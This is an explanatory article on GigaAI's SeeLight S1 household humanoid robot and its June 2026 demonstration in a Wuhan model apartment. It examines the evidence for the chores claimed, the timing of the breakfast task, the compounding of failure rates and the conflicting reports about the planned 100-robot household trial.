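# Household chores done by the SeeLight S1 robot in its June 2026 trial in Wuhan

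## The robot, its maker and the terms needed

The SeeLight S1 is a wheeled humanoid robot for household chores, made by the Chinese company GigaAI. On 5 June 2026, Wu, a reporter for China News Service, asked one of these robots to fetch bread and reheat some chicken wings in a 150-square-metre apartment in Wuhan. *全国首个家庭通用机器人在武汉开启体验* (武, 2026) reports that the food was on the table less than eight minutes after the request.

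### GigaAI and its names

GigaAI is the English name of 极佳视界 (Jijia Shijie), a Beijing company that develops software for robots and self-driving cars and, more recently, its own robots. Its chief executive, Huang Guan, founded it in 2023, according to Zhidongxi's (智东西) *3个月狂揽35亿，全球顶配资本集体重仓极佳视界* (2026), a funding story that closely follows the company's own account. Humanoid Guide's *GigaAI SeeLight S1 begins home pilot deployment in Wuhan, China* gives the founding year as 2025, probably by mistake, since Zhou's (周, 2026) *极佳视界或赴港IPO，冲“世界模型第一股”* lists a first round of seed funding in 2023. The company raised about 3.5 billion yuan in three rounds between March and June 2026, and Huawei's investment arm, Hubble, has held shares since late 2025.

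The names are confusing. Stuff's *chinese robots to be deployed in households* (2026) found several unrelated firms called GigaAI, and the right one's website listed no SeeLight S1, only a very similar-looking robot called the Maker H01. Maker is the company's line for factories and other professional users, and SeeLight is its brand for the home. The brand's Chinese name is 拾光 (Shiguang), so some English reports call the robot the Shiguang S1. The first character means "to pick up", and the second means "light" and is also half of the word for time. A promotional text on China.com (中华网), *媒体聚焦丨红星美凯龙携手拾光 SeeLight，让通用机器人离“家”更近一步* (2026), explains the pun as a wish that families might pick up the time that housework has used up. People in the apartment call the robot "Xiaoguang".

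The maker also appears under other names. China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) attributes the S1 to Hubei Giga World Robot Co, a Wuhan company. Other reports place the executives it quotes, Ye Yun and Zhu Zheng, at GigaAI, so Hubei Giga World Robot is evidently the local arm of the same business. ProPakistani's *China Launches Its First General Purpose Household Robot Shiguang S1* (2026) calls the company "GigaBrain", which is the name of GigaAI's series of robot-control models. Zhu is a co-founder and the chief scientist, and runs the SeeLight brand. Ye heads research and development.

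GigaAI unveiled the S1 on 20 May 2026 in Optics Valley, Wuhan's technology district. The Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Centre helped to develop the robot, as did an industry alliance for humanoid robotics in the same province, according to eWeek's *China Is Testing Household Humanoid Robots* (2026). The company bills the S1 as China's first general-purpose household humanoid. A test with 100 robots followed within weeks.

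### The machine

The S1 is 1.67 metres tall, about the height of an adult, with a rounded body, two arms, grippers for hands and a wheeled base. Wu found its movement smooth and almost silent. It takes up less than one square metre of floor. Its footprint must be a good deal smaller than that if it moves between rooms, because even a base 95 centimetres square would not fit through an ordinary interior door.

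The robot works for eight hours on a two-hour charge. At the pace of the breakfast request, that is enough for about sixty such jobs in a row. Wu is very unlikely to have watched an eight-hour run during a visit, so the battery figures presumably come from the company. Wu could see the wheels and grippers and hear how quiet the robot was.

When the robot first enters a home, it scans the rooms, builds a three-dimensional map and locates the furniture. If the owners later move the sofa, they can tell the robot to relearn the environment, and it updates the map within minutes without a visit from an engineer. The map covers only what changes slowly, such as the position of the microwave. The robot depends on its cameras to detect short-term changes, such as a mug left in front of the microwave.

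GigaAI says the robot also has a "compliant control mechanism" that stops it as soon as it touches a person or a pet. Fang, Long and colleagues (房, 龙, 2026) show why such a mechanism is needed in *市场规模将破110亿美元！频频出圈的人形机器人，为何难以走进家门？*, a Science and Technology Daily article on why humanoid robots have trouble getting into homes. Sun Tao, a professor at Tianjin University, told them that most humanoid arms use stiff position control, in which the motors drive the arm to a set of coordinates even if something is in the way. If the cameras misjudge a distance by a centimetre or so, the arm can hit the wrong thing with a force of tens of kilograms. None of the launch coverage describes an independent test of the S1's stopping mechanism.

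Stuff looked for the S1's weight and strength but found neither, even for the similar Maker H01. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can say whether the S1 could lift a full stockpot or a basket of wet washing. According to eWeek, Zhu hopes to cut the hardware cost to below 100,000 yuan (about $14,700) by June 2027, roughly half the current figure.

The plans for a successor, the SeeLight S2, suggest where the S1 is weak. Wu reports that the developers want to shrink the robot's base by 60%, extend its battery life by 70% and increase its working range by 40%, so that it can clean windows or fetch things at heights of up to 2.2 metres. The smaller base is for narrow passages and small flats, where space is tighter than in a 150-square-metre apartment.

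### Wheels and grippers in a flat

The robotics industry uses "humanoid" loosely for machines with an upright body and two arms at roughly human height, even if they have no legs. Zhidongxi calls the S1 a "wheel-arm robot" in one passage and a general-purpose humanoid in another. GigaAI adds a qualifier when it means a robot with legs. In August 2026 it launched the Maker L01, which the company called a "two-legged humanoid" and which can run, jump and turn somersaults, as the Hong Kong Commercial Daily (香港商報) reported in *極佳視界發布通用雙足人形機器人Maker L01 曾獲華為哈勃投資* (2026). A human-like shape is useful at home because worktops, door handles and shelves are at heights that suit a standing adult.

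A wheeled base makes balance easier. A two-legged robot has to balance constantly, even while it leans over a counter holding a plate, and Sun warned that a robot of 40 to 45 kilograms could injure somebody just by toppling over. The two-legged Maker L01 weighs 42 kilograms. A robot on a broad base can stand still at the counter and move only its arms. However, an ordinary wheeled base can't climb stairs, whereas Unitree's legged G1 climbed some at a trade show in January 2025, according to *Humanoid Robot Price Break*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter item. Door sills, thick rugs and trailing cables can also be awkward for wheels. The base also has to fit wherever the arms need to work, which is hardest in a galley kitchen or a small bathroom.

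Grippers involve a similar trade-off. A simple two-fingered gripper only opens and closes, so the control software mainly has to set its position, angle and grip force. That is enough for a bread packet, a microwave handle or the rim of a plate. The gripper is poorly suited to jobs in which human fingers do several things at once, such as shifting a fork within the hand or separating one thin plastic bag from another. Hands with more fingers cost more, and the software has to control every extra joint. Unitree charged $16,000 for a G1 with three-fingered hands and $21,000 for one with five-fingered hands.

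### Terms, with examples from the kitchen

To reheat chicken wings, a robot must drive to the counter, grasp the dish, open the microwave door, put the dish in, shut the door, set the timer, wait, open the door again, take the dish out, and carry it to the table. Each part that the robot handles as a unit, such as opening the microwave door, is a *subtask*. A chore made of many subtasks that must succeed in order is a *long-horizon task*. Wu credits the robot with seven "subtasks", but these are whole chores under the definition used here. They include washing dishes and heating food, and Wu notes that heating food alone takes more than ten steps.

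Chores with many steps are hard because small failure rates compound. If a chore has ten subtasks, each succeeds 95% of the time, and any failure ends the attempt, the robot finishes the chore in about 60% of attempts (0.95¹⁰). Raising each subtask's success rate to 99% raises the total to about 90%. If the robot instead detects each failure and gets one retry with the same 95% chance of success, it finishes about 97.5% of the time. This calculation is simplified, since a dropped dish of wings allows no second try, but it shows why a robot can look competent at each movement and still often fail to produce a meal.

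The *success rate* is the share of attempts in which the robot finishes a task, under a stated rule for what counts as finished. If the wings reach the table lukewarm, or the robot leaves the microwave door open, one experimenter may count a success and another a failure. A time limit also affects the rate.

Most rules also have to deal with human help. An *intervention* is any moment when a person helps, corrects or takes over from the robot during a task, from nudging a plate two centimetres closer to pressing the emergency stop. In *teleoperation*, a person controls the robot's movements, on the spot or at a distance, for example by closing a hand to make the gripper close on a microwave handle. This is a problem only when an audience takes a teleoperated robot for an autonomous one. Developers use teleoperation to record examples for training, and Zhu Xiyong (朱, 2025), writing in the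 Hubei Daily, watched trainers at the Hubei innovation centre guide robots through pouring water and serving food. Some companies build it into the product. eWeek mentions Gatsby, a San Francisco startup whose remote staff take over when a household job gets difficult.

When the robot acts on its own, the usual controller is a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA. A VLA is a neural network, a program that gets its behaviour from training examples rather than hand-written rules. It takes camera images and an instruction in words, and outputs robot movements. Given "open the microwave" and images of the kitchen, it produces a short stretch of arm and gripper motion, then takes in new images and produces the next. GigaAI's GigaBrain models are VLAs.

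Carrying out an instruction is usually harder for a robot than interpreting it. Ye gave Fang and colleagues the example of asking a robot to hand over the glass of water on the table. Today's models can easily interpret the sentence, but it doesn't contain the details the robot needs to act on it. The robot must locate the glass exactly, grip it with the right force, move steadily if it is full, and not let go until the other person has taken hold.

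A *world model* is meant to supply some of that missing knowledge. It is a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras will see next. Chen Yingying, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave the example of a half-full glass at the edge of a table, which a robot should recognise as fragile and easily knocked over. Given a picture of that glass and a planned sweep of the arm, a good world model would generate images of the glass falling, and the robot could choose another movement. GigaAI has made world models the centre of its strategy. Wang Zhongyuan, who heads the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, told the same newspaper that the field still lacks a model able to understand, reason and plan across time, space and physical law.

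### The kinds of evidence

Eyewitness reporting is the most direct evidence about the S1 itself, and there is little of it. Wu saw the robot work and gave a time. One finished breakfast shows that the robot can do the job, but not how often it succeeds, since a robot that fails half the time could still succeed on the one occasion a visitor watches. Wu also does not say whether anyone stood ready to intervene. The setting matters too, because *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, a Global Times article by Shen and Du (2026), calls it a *model apartment*, meaning a furnished flat for demonstration and testing with no family living in it. The article adds an interview with Zhu, but takes its description of the robot at work from Chinese news coverage and its photograph from Zhu, so it is not a second, independent sighting.

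GigaAI's own statements cover far more chores. Its promotional video shows the S1 making a bed, cooking tomatoes and eggs, and cleaning a toilet. The video is good evidence of what the company wants the robot to do, but weaker evidence of what it does reliably, since a video can leave out failed takes. The company was also raising money that spring and considering a stock-market listing by July, which gave it a strong reason to show the robot at its best.

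GigaAI's technical papers give a better account of how its models turn images and words into movement, with enough detail for other researchers to check and criticise. They are less clearly connected to the June demonstration, because neither Wu nor Shen and Du say which software version ran on the robot in Wuhan.

Controlled experiments provide the strongest available evidence of a robot's reliability. The robot attempts the same task many times, and researchers count the failures using a set rule for success. The resulting success rate describes that robot with those objects in that room, and it may be lower in an unfamiliar kitchen.

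The most relevant evidence comes from occupied homes, but it concerns other companies' robots. Asia News Network's *I hired a humanoid robot to help clean my home* describes a cleaning service whose robots had worked in nearly 200 homes. The customer paid the same for three hours with or without the robot, and a human cleaner did most of the chores.

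## The reporter's visit of 5 June 2026

Wu visited the apartment, in Wuhan's Optics Valley, sixteen days after GigaAI unveiled the robot in the same district. Wu's report opens with the request to the robot: "Get me some bread, then heat the chicken wings in the microwave." According to Shen and Du, the robot rolled to a counter, picked up the bread, heated the chicken in the microwave and served the meal. Both accounts give a time of under eight minutes, which Wu counts from the spoken request until the food reached the dining table.

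The chicken wings for the breakfast were probably already on the counter, since the caption to the Global Times photograph describes the robot moving to a counter and picking up the chicken, and neither account mentions a refrigerator. A refrigerator would have made the job harder, because the robot would have had to pull open a second door against its magnetic seal and then find the wings among whatever else was on the shelves. Neither account says whether the wings were on a plate or in a container, or whether the robot took the bread to the table first.

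### Eight minutes from request to table

The eight minutes include the microwave's running time, which neither account gives and which would be the same for a person. A small plate of cooked wings usually needs between one and three minutes in a domestic microwave, so if the total was close to eight minutes, the robot spent roughly five to seven interpreting the request, driving, grasping, opening doors and putting things down. A person in a familiar kitchen would need perhaps one or two minutes for the same movements, so the robot was probably several times slower at the physical work. The delay matters less to someone who can get dressed in the meantime than to someone waiting in the kitchen.

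The robot could probably have saved time by starting the microwave first and getting the bread while the wings heated, as a person usually would. Wu asked for the bread first, and Shen and Du also put the bread first, so the robot probably followed the order of the request and then waited at the microwave. That would be reasonable, but it gives no evidence that the robot can rearrange a plan to save time.

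The robot may have fumbled a grasp and tried again, but it can hardly have ruined one plate of wings and started over with another in under eight minutes. The time does not show whether it made any attempts before Wu spoke.

### The dishes and the laundry

Shen and Du write that the robot that served breakfast also cleared the table and loaded the dishes into a dishwasher. A second S1, working in the apartment at the same time, took clothes out of a dryer, folded them and put them in a wardrobe.

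The evidence for these chores is weaker than the evidence for the breakfast, which Wu ordered in person. Wu's report describes only one robot, and mentions washing dishes and folding clothes only in a list of seven things the robot can do. It presents the robot's height, grippers and quiet movement as things Wu saw in the apartment, but doesn't present the chores that way. Shen and Du credit their description to a report on the China News Service website, chinanews.com, from Sunday 7 June. However, the version of Wu's report on Science and Technology Daily's website that morning doesn't mention a second robot, dishwasher, dryer or wardrobe. Shen and Du may have used a longer version or another article from the same agency. Either way, their account of the dishes and laundry is second-hand and doesn't name anyone who watched the chores being done.

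Wu's "washing dishes" probably means loading the dishwasher, as in Shen and Du's account, which is easier for a robot than washing up by hand. To load a dishwasher, a robot has to pick up each item, turn it the right way round and slot it into a rack. To wash up by hand, it would also have to handle slippery plates under running water and press a sponge against the food with the right force. Neither Wu nor Shen and Du say how many dishes there were, or whether the robot added detergent and started the machine.

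Clothes are difficult because, unlike plates, they change shape when a gripper picks them up. A shirt from the dryer is a crumpled heap, and the robot has to find a corner or a seam before it can begin to fold. Towels are much easier than long-sleeved shirts. Shen and Du don't say what the garments were or how many there were, so their description could refer to two towels or a family's weekly wash.

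The scene involved two robots, and neither account describes one of them working in the kitchen and then folding laundry. GigaAI could have prepared one robot for the kitchen and the other for clothes, each with its own version of the software. The scene is good evidence that the S1's arms and grippers suit both kinds of work, but not that one robot can switch between them, as it would need to in a household with only one. The kitchen was also not new to the robot, which had learned the chores on site.

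### Where the accounts differ

The two accounts differ on what the robot was asked to do. In Shen and Du's version, the command was "Xiaoguang, please prepare breakfast", which doesn't specify the food, appliance or order of work, while the command in Wu's version specifies all three. The shorter command seems much harder for the robot, because it has to decide what to make.

"Prepare breakfast" might be the easier of the two commands. The developers could have linked the phrase to one fixed menu of bread and wings, so that the robot only had to recognise it and start a familiar routine. Zhu told the Global Times that the robot doesn't follow pre-written scripts and plans the necessary steps itself. One run with either command can't show whether it does. A better test would be a request that the developers had not prepared for, such as warming the bread and serving the wings cold.

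Shen and Du give no date for the scene they describe, so the two commands may come from separate runs. But the size of the apartment, the food and the time all match. Most likely, either both accounts describe the same run and one paraphrases the command, or the robot prepared the same breakfast for more than one visitor as a standard demonstration.

A smaller difference concerns the food. Shen and Du write "fried chicken" in one place and "chicken wings" in another, while Wu mentions only wings. The dish was presumably fried chicken wings, and the difference would hardly affect the robot.

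Wu calls the place the reporter visited simply an apartment, as does the Japanese version of Wu's report that People's Daily Online published on 10 June. Shen and Du call it a "model apartment", and the timetable supports their description. China Daily reported on 8 June that the free trial in ordinary households was due to begin in the third quarter of the year, and Wu also puts the 100 free trial places in that quarter, so families had not yet started living with the robots under that scheme on 5 June.

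The apartment may have been in Guanggu Zhiyu, a housing development for skilled workers in Optics Valley. Fang and colleagues report that GigaAI began testing the S1 there on 31 May, five days before Wu's visit, and that the robots would move into residents' homes in batches from the third quarter. They don't mention the visit, so the link is a guess based on the dates and the district. They call these "real household" tests, which shows how loosely the coverage uses that term, since a model apartment lacks the stray shoes, dirty pans and pets of an occupied home unless staff add them.

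eWeek's *China's GigaAI Sends 100 Humanoid Robots Into Homes for Real-World Chore Trial* (2026) is a later summary of the Global Times and China Daily articles, with no new eyewitness account. Its headline says the robots went into homes, but its text places them in "model homes" and a "demonstration apartment". Its picture shows the S1 hanging a shirt on a balcony rack, a chore that neither account of the visit includes. GigaAI's promotional video shows the robot hanging out laundry and feeding fish, although the project manager, Shang Dengke, told Wu that the team was still teaching it to feed goldfish.

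### What neither account records

The robots' time was reported only for breakfast, not for clearing the table, loading the dishwasher or folding the clothes.

Shen and Du mention media reports about people who had tried robot housekeeping services. Tidying four books could take more than five minutes, folding one garment often took over ten, and a robot sometimes spilled water when it reached for a mug. These figures concern other robots. Shen and Du don't attribute them to the S1, whose free household trial had not started. But eWeek repeats them in a passage about the S1's limitations and writes that "the robot" can spill water, so a reader would naturally take them as results for the S1. The figures are a useful warning about such robots in general, but they don't provide the missing timings from Wuhan.

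The number of attempts is also missing. The robot may have served breakfast correctly on the first request that day, or the staff may have rehearsed the task with it all morning. Rehearsal would be normal before a press visit and not dishonest, but it would change what the result means. If the staff had run the same breakfast several times with the bread and the wings in the same places, the robot would have had to handle very little variation when Wu arrived.

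The accounts also don't include any information about failures or whether the wings were hot. The robot could have dropped a piece of bread or missed the door handle twice and still served the meal in time.

Wu quotes both Shang and Zhu but doesn't say where the conversations took place or whether any GigaAI employees stood near the robot while it worked.

The most serious omission is whether the robot was teleoperated, since a human operator would then have been doing the housework. Wu writes that the robot can complete its chores "independently", but this describes its abilities in general. Zhu denies that the robot follows scripts, but a teleoperated robot wouldn't follow one either. There is no evidence that anybody was steering the S1 on 5 June, and GigaAI's software is meant to work without an operator. But neither account mentions a check, such as asking the staff to show the control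 station or to cut the robot's outside network connection. Cutting the connection would be conclusive only if the robot's software runs entirely on board.

Ye told China Daily that the robot keeps working until it finishes, even when someone deliberately disrupts it. Wu and the Global Times describe no such disruption. Moving the wings while the robot was reaching for them would have been another informative test.

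Companies can publish this kind of information. Zhou Jiaqi (周, 2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, cites the American company Sunday as reporting that its robot Memo carried out 121 clothes-folding tasks in 20 homes, with no teleoperation for 99.8% of the task time.

### Reheating the wings, step by step

Heating food takes more than ten steps, but Wu names only grasping, opening and closing the door, and timing. The table lists the rest for a plate of wings that starts on the counter. "Reported" means Wu, or Shen and Du, mention the action. "Inferred" means they don't, but the wings could hardly have been served without it.

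| Step | Action | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive to the counter | Reported |
| 2 | Grasp the wings or their dish | Reported |
| 3 | Carry them to the microwave | Inferred |
| 4 | Open the microwave door | Reported |
| 5 | Put the dish inside and let go | Inferred |
| 6 | Close the door | Reported |
| 7 | Set the timer and start the microwave | Timing reported, start inferred |
| 8 | Wait and recognise that heating has finished | Inferred |
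| 9 | Open the door again | Inferred |
| 10 | Grasp the hot dish and take it out | Inferred |
| 11 | Carry it to the dining table | Reported |
| 12 | Put it down and let go | Reported as the result |

The count of twelve depends partly on what counts as a step. GigaAI's engineers might treat steps 2 and 3 as one movement, or split step 7 into turning a dial and pressing a button. Closing the empty microwave at the end would add a thirteenth step. Any count from eleven to nineteen fits Wu's phrase.

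Several of the inferred steps are harder than they sound. To open the microwave door, the robot has to pull the handle along an arc while keeping its arm and base out of the way. It has to park far enough away that the door doesn't hit it, but close enough to reach the back of the microwave. When it puts the dish into the narrow space inside, its arm may block a camera's view. A dish that overhangs the turntable can also jam against the wall when the turntable rotates.

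Step 8 takes very little movement, but a robot that relies on its current camera image can easily get it wrong. A closed microwave full of cold wings looks much like one full of hot wings. To tell the difference, the robot needs a record of having started the timer, a view of the display or the sound of the beep. Otherwise, it might take the wings out too soon or heat them twice. The accounts don't explain how the S1 solves this problem.

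The bread adds at least four steps, because the robot has to find it, grasp it, carry it and put it down. That brings the whole request to about sixteen steps. If everything except the heating took five to seven minutes, the robot averaged 20 to 28 seconds on each of the other fifteen steps. That is slow for closing a door but plausible for driving across a large room with a plate.

### How small errors add up

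Small failure rates compound over these twelve steps. If each step independently has the same chance *p* of success, and one failure ruins the attempt, the chance of completing all twelve is *p*¹². This is about 89% when *p* is 99%, and about 54% when *p* is 95%.

If the robot can retry each failed step once, with the same 95% chance of success, its success rate rises to 99.75% for each step and about 97% for all twelve steps together. The next table gives the results for the wings alone and for the full request with the bread.

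| Success per step | Wings, 12 steps | Wings, one retry per step | Wings and bread, 16 steps | Wings and bread, one retry per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 89% | 19% | 85% |
| 95% | 54% | 97% | 44% | 96% |
| 99% | 89% | 99.9% | 85% | 99.8% |

A robot that succeeds at 90% of its steps and can recover from mistakes does about as well as one that succeeds at 99% but can't recover. This is why developers put so much work into recovery. Recovery also takes little time when failures are rare. A robot that succeeds at 95% of its steps needs, on average, fewer than one retry in a twelve-step chore.

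In a real kitchen, the robot can't notice or undo every mistake. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and only half of the failures allow a second try, the success rate for the wings falls from 97% to about 73%.

The steps also differ in difficulty, and one unreliable step can cause most of the failures. If the robot manages eleven steps 99% of the time but gets the dish out of the microwave only 80% of the time, it completes the chore in about 72% of attempts. The developers would then gain far more by improving that step than by making small improvements to the other eleven.

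The most doubtful assumption is that the steps fail independently. Poor light can spoil the robot's view of the dish, the door handle and the table on the same morning. Failures that share a cause tend to fall in the same attempts, so the success rate for the whole chore is higher than the product of the rates for each step. In the extreme case, a robot that fails at every step on one morning in twenty and at none on the others has a 95% success rate for each step and for the whole chore. Retries would then be useless, because the second try would fail for the same reason as the first.

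The same arithmetic shows why a missing record of interventions matters so much. A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time and cannot retry completes all twelve steps in 54% of attempts. If a member of staff quietly corrects up to one failed step per attempt, the robot appears to succeed in about 88%.

### What one success can show

The robot succeeded in the only attempt recorded during the visit. At 95% confidence, its true success rate could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. Rates below 5% are excluded because they would give a single attempt less than a 5% chance of success, which is the conventional cutoff. This is a one-sided bound, which limits only how low the rate could be. The stricter two-sided version puts the lower limit at 2.5%.

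If a robot succeeds in all *n* independent attempts, the lower limit on its success rate is the value of *p* for which *p*ⁿ equals 0.05. As *n* grows, this limit rises quickly at first and then more slowly.

| Successes without a failure | Lowest success rate compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

Even if the two wordings of the command came from two separate, successful runs, the lower limit on the robot's success rate would rise only to 22%. Counting the steps separately doesn't help much either. If the robot did all twelve steps of the reheating correctly at the first try, and all were equally hard, the lowest success rate per step compatible with that result would be about 78%. Twelve steps at that rate give 5% for the whole chore, the same limit as for a single run.

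Even so, 5% is a poor estimate of the robot's success rate. GigaAI would have been reckless to invite a reporter to watch a robot that failed nineteen times out of twenty, and a robot with a 90% success rate is eighteen times as likely to succeed during a visit as one with a 5% rate. A successful visit is much weaker evidence for choosing between more realistic rates. A robot that works 90% of the time is only twice as likely to succeed during a visit as one that works 45% of the time, though a family would find the two very different to live with.

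A reader who initially considered every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely would, after this one successful run, see a 75% chance that the S1 succeeds more than half the time. That calculation assumes the run was a fair sample. If GigaAI chose the menu, set out the food and scheduled the visit after good rehearsals, the result mostly shows how well the robot does under conditions its makers selected.

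Better evidence would not have taken long to collect. To support a claim of at least 95% reliability at this confidence level, the robot would have to serve the same breakfast 59 times in a row without failing. At eight minutes each, the servings would take just under eight hours, or about one charge of the S1's battery. Someone would also need time to put everything back after each one.

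## The company's claims and the test with 100 robots

GigaAI says the S1 can do far more than make breakfast. Wu reports that the robot can do seven chores independently but names only four: heating food, washing dishes, folding clothes and cleaning tabletops. China Daily describes a promotional video that follows the robot through a whole day and shows about thirteen chores. Even if the video includes all three unnamed chores, roughly half the chores it shows are not among the seven.

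### What supports each chore

Hanging out laundry has slightly better support than most of what the video shows. Asia News Network's *Robot housekeepers in China set to enter homes in trial* (2026) includes a photograph of the S1 hanging out clothes, which the caption dates to the launch on 20 May. eWeek's picture of the robot at a balcony rack also came from China Daily and may be the same one. The robot may have needed several attempts or a person at the controls, which a photograph would not show.

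The table ranks the chores by the best evidence for each.

| Best evidence | Chores |
|---|---|
| Wu gave the order and timed the result | Fetching bread, reheating chicken wings, serving them |
| Shen and Du's second-hand account of the model apartment | Clearing the table, loading the dishwasher, emptying the dryer, folding clothes, putting them in a wardrobe |
| Wu's list of seven, with no description of the robot at work | Cleaning tabletops, and three chores that Wu doesn't name |
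| A photograph dated to the launch | Hanging out laundry |
| Company footage only | Making a bed, chopping vegetables, cooking tomatoes and eggs, pouring milk, loading a washing machine, tidying a bathroom, cleaning a toilet, straightening a sofa and tea table, watering plants, opening curtains |
| Still in training in June | Feeding goldfish (also in the video), arranging flowers, tidying toys |
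| Future skills | Reading picture books, keeping people company and looking after them, clearing up after pets |

The video shows the robot feeding goldfish, a chore it was still learning in June. GigaAI may have filmed one good attempt early on, or the robot may have managed with one tank and one tub of food but not with others. Either way, the company put the chore in the video before the robot had mastered it. The same could be true of the cooking and the toilet cleaning, for which the video is the only evidence.

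Cooking is also much riskier than reheating. The robot has to handle a knife, hot oil and liquid egg, and it can't undo a mistake such as burning the eggs. No reporter describes seeing the S1 use a knife or a hob. The toilet scene raises a hygiene problem, because the grippers that clean the toilet also serve the food. In the video, the robot cleans its grippers with wet wipes afterwards, but a laboratory swab would be needed to show whether that gets the joints and pads clean enough for a kitchen.

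### Testing the claims about ability

Zhu and Ye also make general claims about how the robot works. Zhu told Shen and Du that it follows no script, contrasting it with stage robots that perform a choreographed dance. By that standard, any robot that looks at a plate and adjusts its arm to the plate's position is unscripted. Testers could check whether the S1 is unscripted in this limited sense by moving the plate 20 centimetres between attempts.

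Zhu also claims that the robot plans the necessary steps itself. This is harder to prove, because the robot could adjust every grasp and still follow preset sequences of steps. To test planning, an outsider would have to write new requests, such as taking a towel from the dryer and laying it on the dining table, after GigaAI had frozen the software. The requests should use only actions the robot already knows, because Wu says each step in a chore takes more than a thousand training runs to perfect. If the robot carried out most of twenty such requests, it would probably not be following preset sequences.

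Ye says the robot understands and carries out commands in everyday spoken language. Wu's detailed request was an easy case. A better test would have people who had never used the robot ask for the same breakfast in their own words and accents, with the television on, and sometimes change their minds halfway through. Testers would also need to start the same chore with a standard command in a quiet room, so that they could distinguish errors in understanding speech from physical errors such as dropping a plate. Some requests should be ambiguous, such as "heat that up" when there are two dishes on the counter, and the robot should ask which one. These would probably be the most revealing, because Li Yonglu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, whom Shen and Du cite, thinks that robots still struggle with judgement, understanding and reasoning.

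Ye claims that the robot keeps working through disturbances, but in May eWeek described a safety stop. Both can be true if the robot works around a moved plate but stops when a person is in the way. A test would have to cover both cases and record how the robot resumes after a stop, perhaps while holding a hot dish.

Testers could introduce the harmless disturbances in a randomly chosen half of the attempts, for example by pushing the microwave door shut again. If the robot finished 90% of undisturbed breakfasts and only 60% of disturbed ones, they would need about 32 attempts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At eight minutes each, all 64 attempts would take about eight and a half hours.

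Ye told China Daily that when someone rearranges the furniture, the robot takes in its new surroundings "in real time" and adjusts. This is hard to reconcile with the spoken command to "relearn the environment", which takes minutes. Most likely, the robot can use its cameras to steer around a displaced chair at once, but needs a new map if the dining table or the microwave has moved. If so, Ye's statement is accurate for small changes but overstated for large ones, and the household would have to know which changes require the command. If an owner moved the table and forgot to give the command, the robot might carry a plate to the table's old position.

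Testers could settle this by moving the table two metres and asking the robot for breakfast without telling it about the move. They would then give the command, wait for the new map and ask again. If the robot succeeded both times, the result would support Ye's claim. If it succeeded only after the command, the minutes it spent relearning should count as part of the time for the chore.

Zhu and Ye both say that the robot keeps learning through use. They could mean that a robot in one kitchen improves through its own mistakes there, or that GigaAI gathers recordings from many homes and sends out better software. Ye plans to use data from the trial for "iterative upgrades", which suggests that at least some of the learning happens at the company. Testers could measure the robot's own learning by switching off software updates for a month and giving it the same chores on the first and last days.

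### Where the 100 robots were

Reports disagree about how many robots had reached homes by June and when families would get them. According to tech360.tv, Zhu had earlier said in Changjiang Daily, a Wuhan newspaper, that families in Wuhan would receive the robot for free testing as early as the first half of 2027. By June, the date had moved up to the third quarter of 2026. Yicai Global's *Chinese Embodied AI, Robotics Developer GigaAI Raises USD518 Million Over Three Months* adds that the S1 had received about 100 orders and that mass delivery would begin in the next quarter.

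| Account | The 100 robots | Free trial for families |
|---|---|---|
| tech360.tv, May | No location given | As early as the first half of 2027 |
| eWeek, 25 May | Going into employee housing from late May | First half of 2027 |
| Humanoid Guide, May | Going into "employees' homes" at the end of May | First half of 2027 |
| Wu, 7 June | Already in residential communities | 100 places in the third quarter of 2026 |
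| Shen and Du, 7 June | Already in household testing | Third quarter of 2026 |
| eWeek, 7 June | Already in household environments | No separate date |
| China Daily, 8 June | Going to ordinary households | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Zhidongxi, 15 June | On order, with large-scale operation from the third quarter | No separate date |
| Yicai Global, June | About 100 on order, with mass delivery from the third quarter | No separate date |

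If mass delivery was to begin in July at the earliest, all 100 robots can hardly have been in homes on 7 June. Zhidongxi also reports that large-scale operation would start only in the third quarter. Some robots were at work, since Shen and Du describe two in the model apartment, but none of the June reports gives a location for the other 98. At two per apartment, all 100 would have needed 50 apartments like it. The statement that the first hundred had moved into communities probably describes the planned size of the programme rather than the number of robots on site.

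The "employee housing" in eWeek's May article was linked to high-tech industrial zones, which fits Guanggu Zhiyu, the housing development where testing began on 31 May. Humanoid Guide describes the same stage as "internal testing" in employees' homes. This suggests that GigaAI's own staff were taking robots home, which is probably a misunderstanding.

Robots in workers' flats don't necessarily live with anyone. Two such flats in Beijing's Haidian District became training sites, where trainers guide robots through washing cups and making beds, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Robots Move into Talent Apartments in Beijing* (2026). The model apartment in Wuhan where the S1 learned its chores seems to have served a similar purpose.

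It is also unclear whether the programme involved 100 robots or 200. Wu mentions 100 robots in communities and then 100 free places for families with older people, children or pets. China Daily mentions only one batch of 100, for ordinary households. The order figures also suggest a single batch, so GigaAI probably meant to test the robots in furnished flats and then pass them on to families. Zhidongxi doesn't name a buyer for the 100 units. The trial could still be free for families if someone else, such as a housing operator or a public body, paid for the robots.

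Both dates for the family trial come from Zhu, so the difference isn't a disagreement between independent sources. The company may have brought the trial forward by at least three months, or it may have planned a small trial for 2026 and a wider one for 2027. The first explanation is more likely, because eWeek's May article says the 2027 trial is aimed at homes with older people, children or pets, and Wu lists the same groups for the third quarter of 2026.

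By 8 June the company's WeChat account had received more than 2,000 messages from people who wanted to take part, about twenty for each place. One came from a couple, both 75, who struggled with cooking and cleaning and also hoped the robot would chat with them and remind them to take their medication. Only company footage shows the robot cooking, and neither Wu nor China Daily lists medication reminders among its abilities. Zhu said the company would choose families who reflected real life and a range of family structures. The size of their homes would matter too, because choosing only large flats would hide the problems that the S1's base causes in small ones.

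Ye said that GigaAI would collect data while the robot worked, with the users' informed consent, and use it only for product research and improvement. Ye's statement doesn't establish whether camera images leave the home or what happens when a visitor who hasn't consented walks into the kitchen.

### What happened after June

As of early December 2026, no results from the Wuhan trial had been published, including success rates, the number of interventions and the number of participating homes. There were also no reports that GigaAI had launched the SeeLight S2, which was due in the third quarter along with the family trial.

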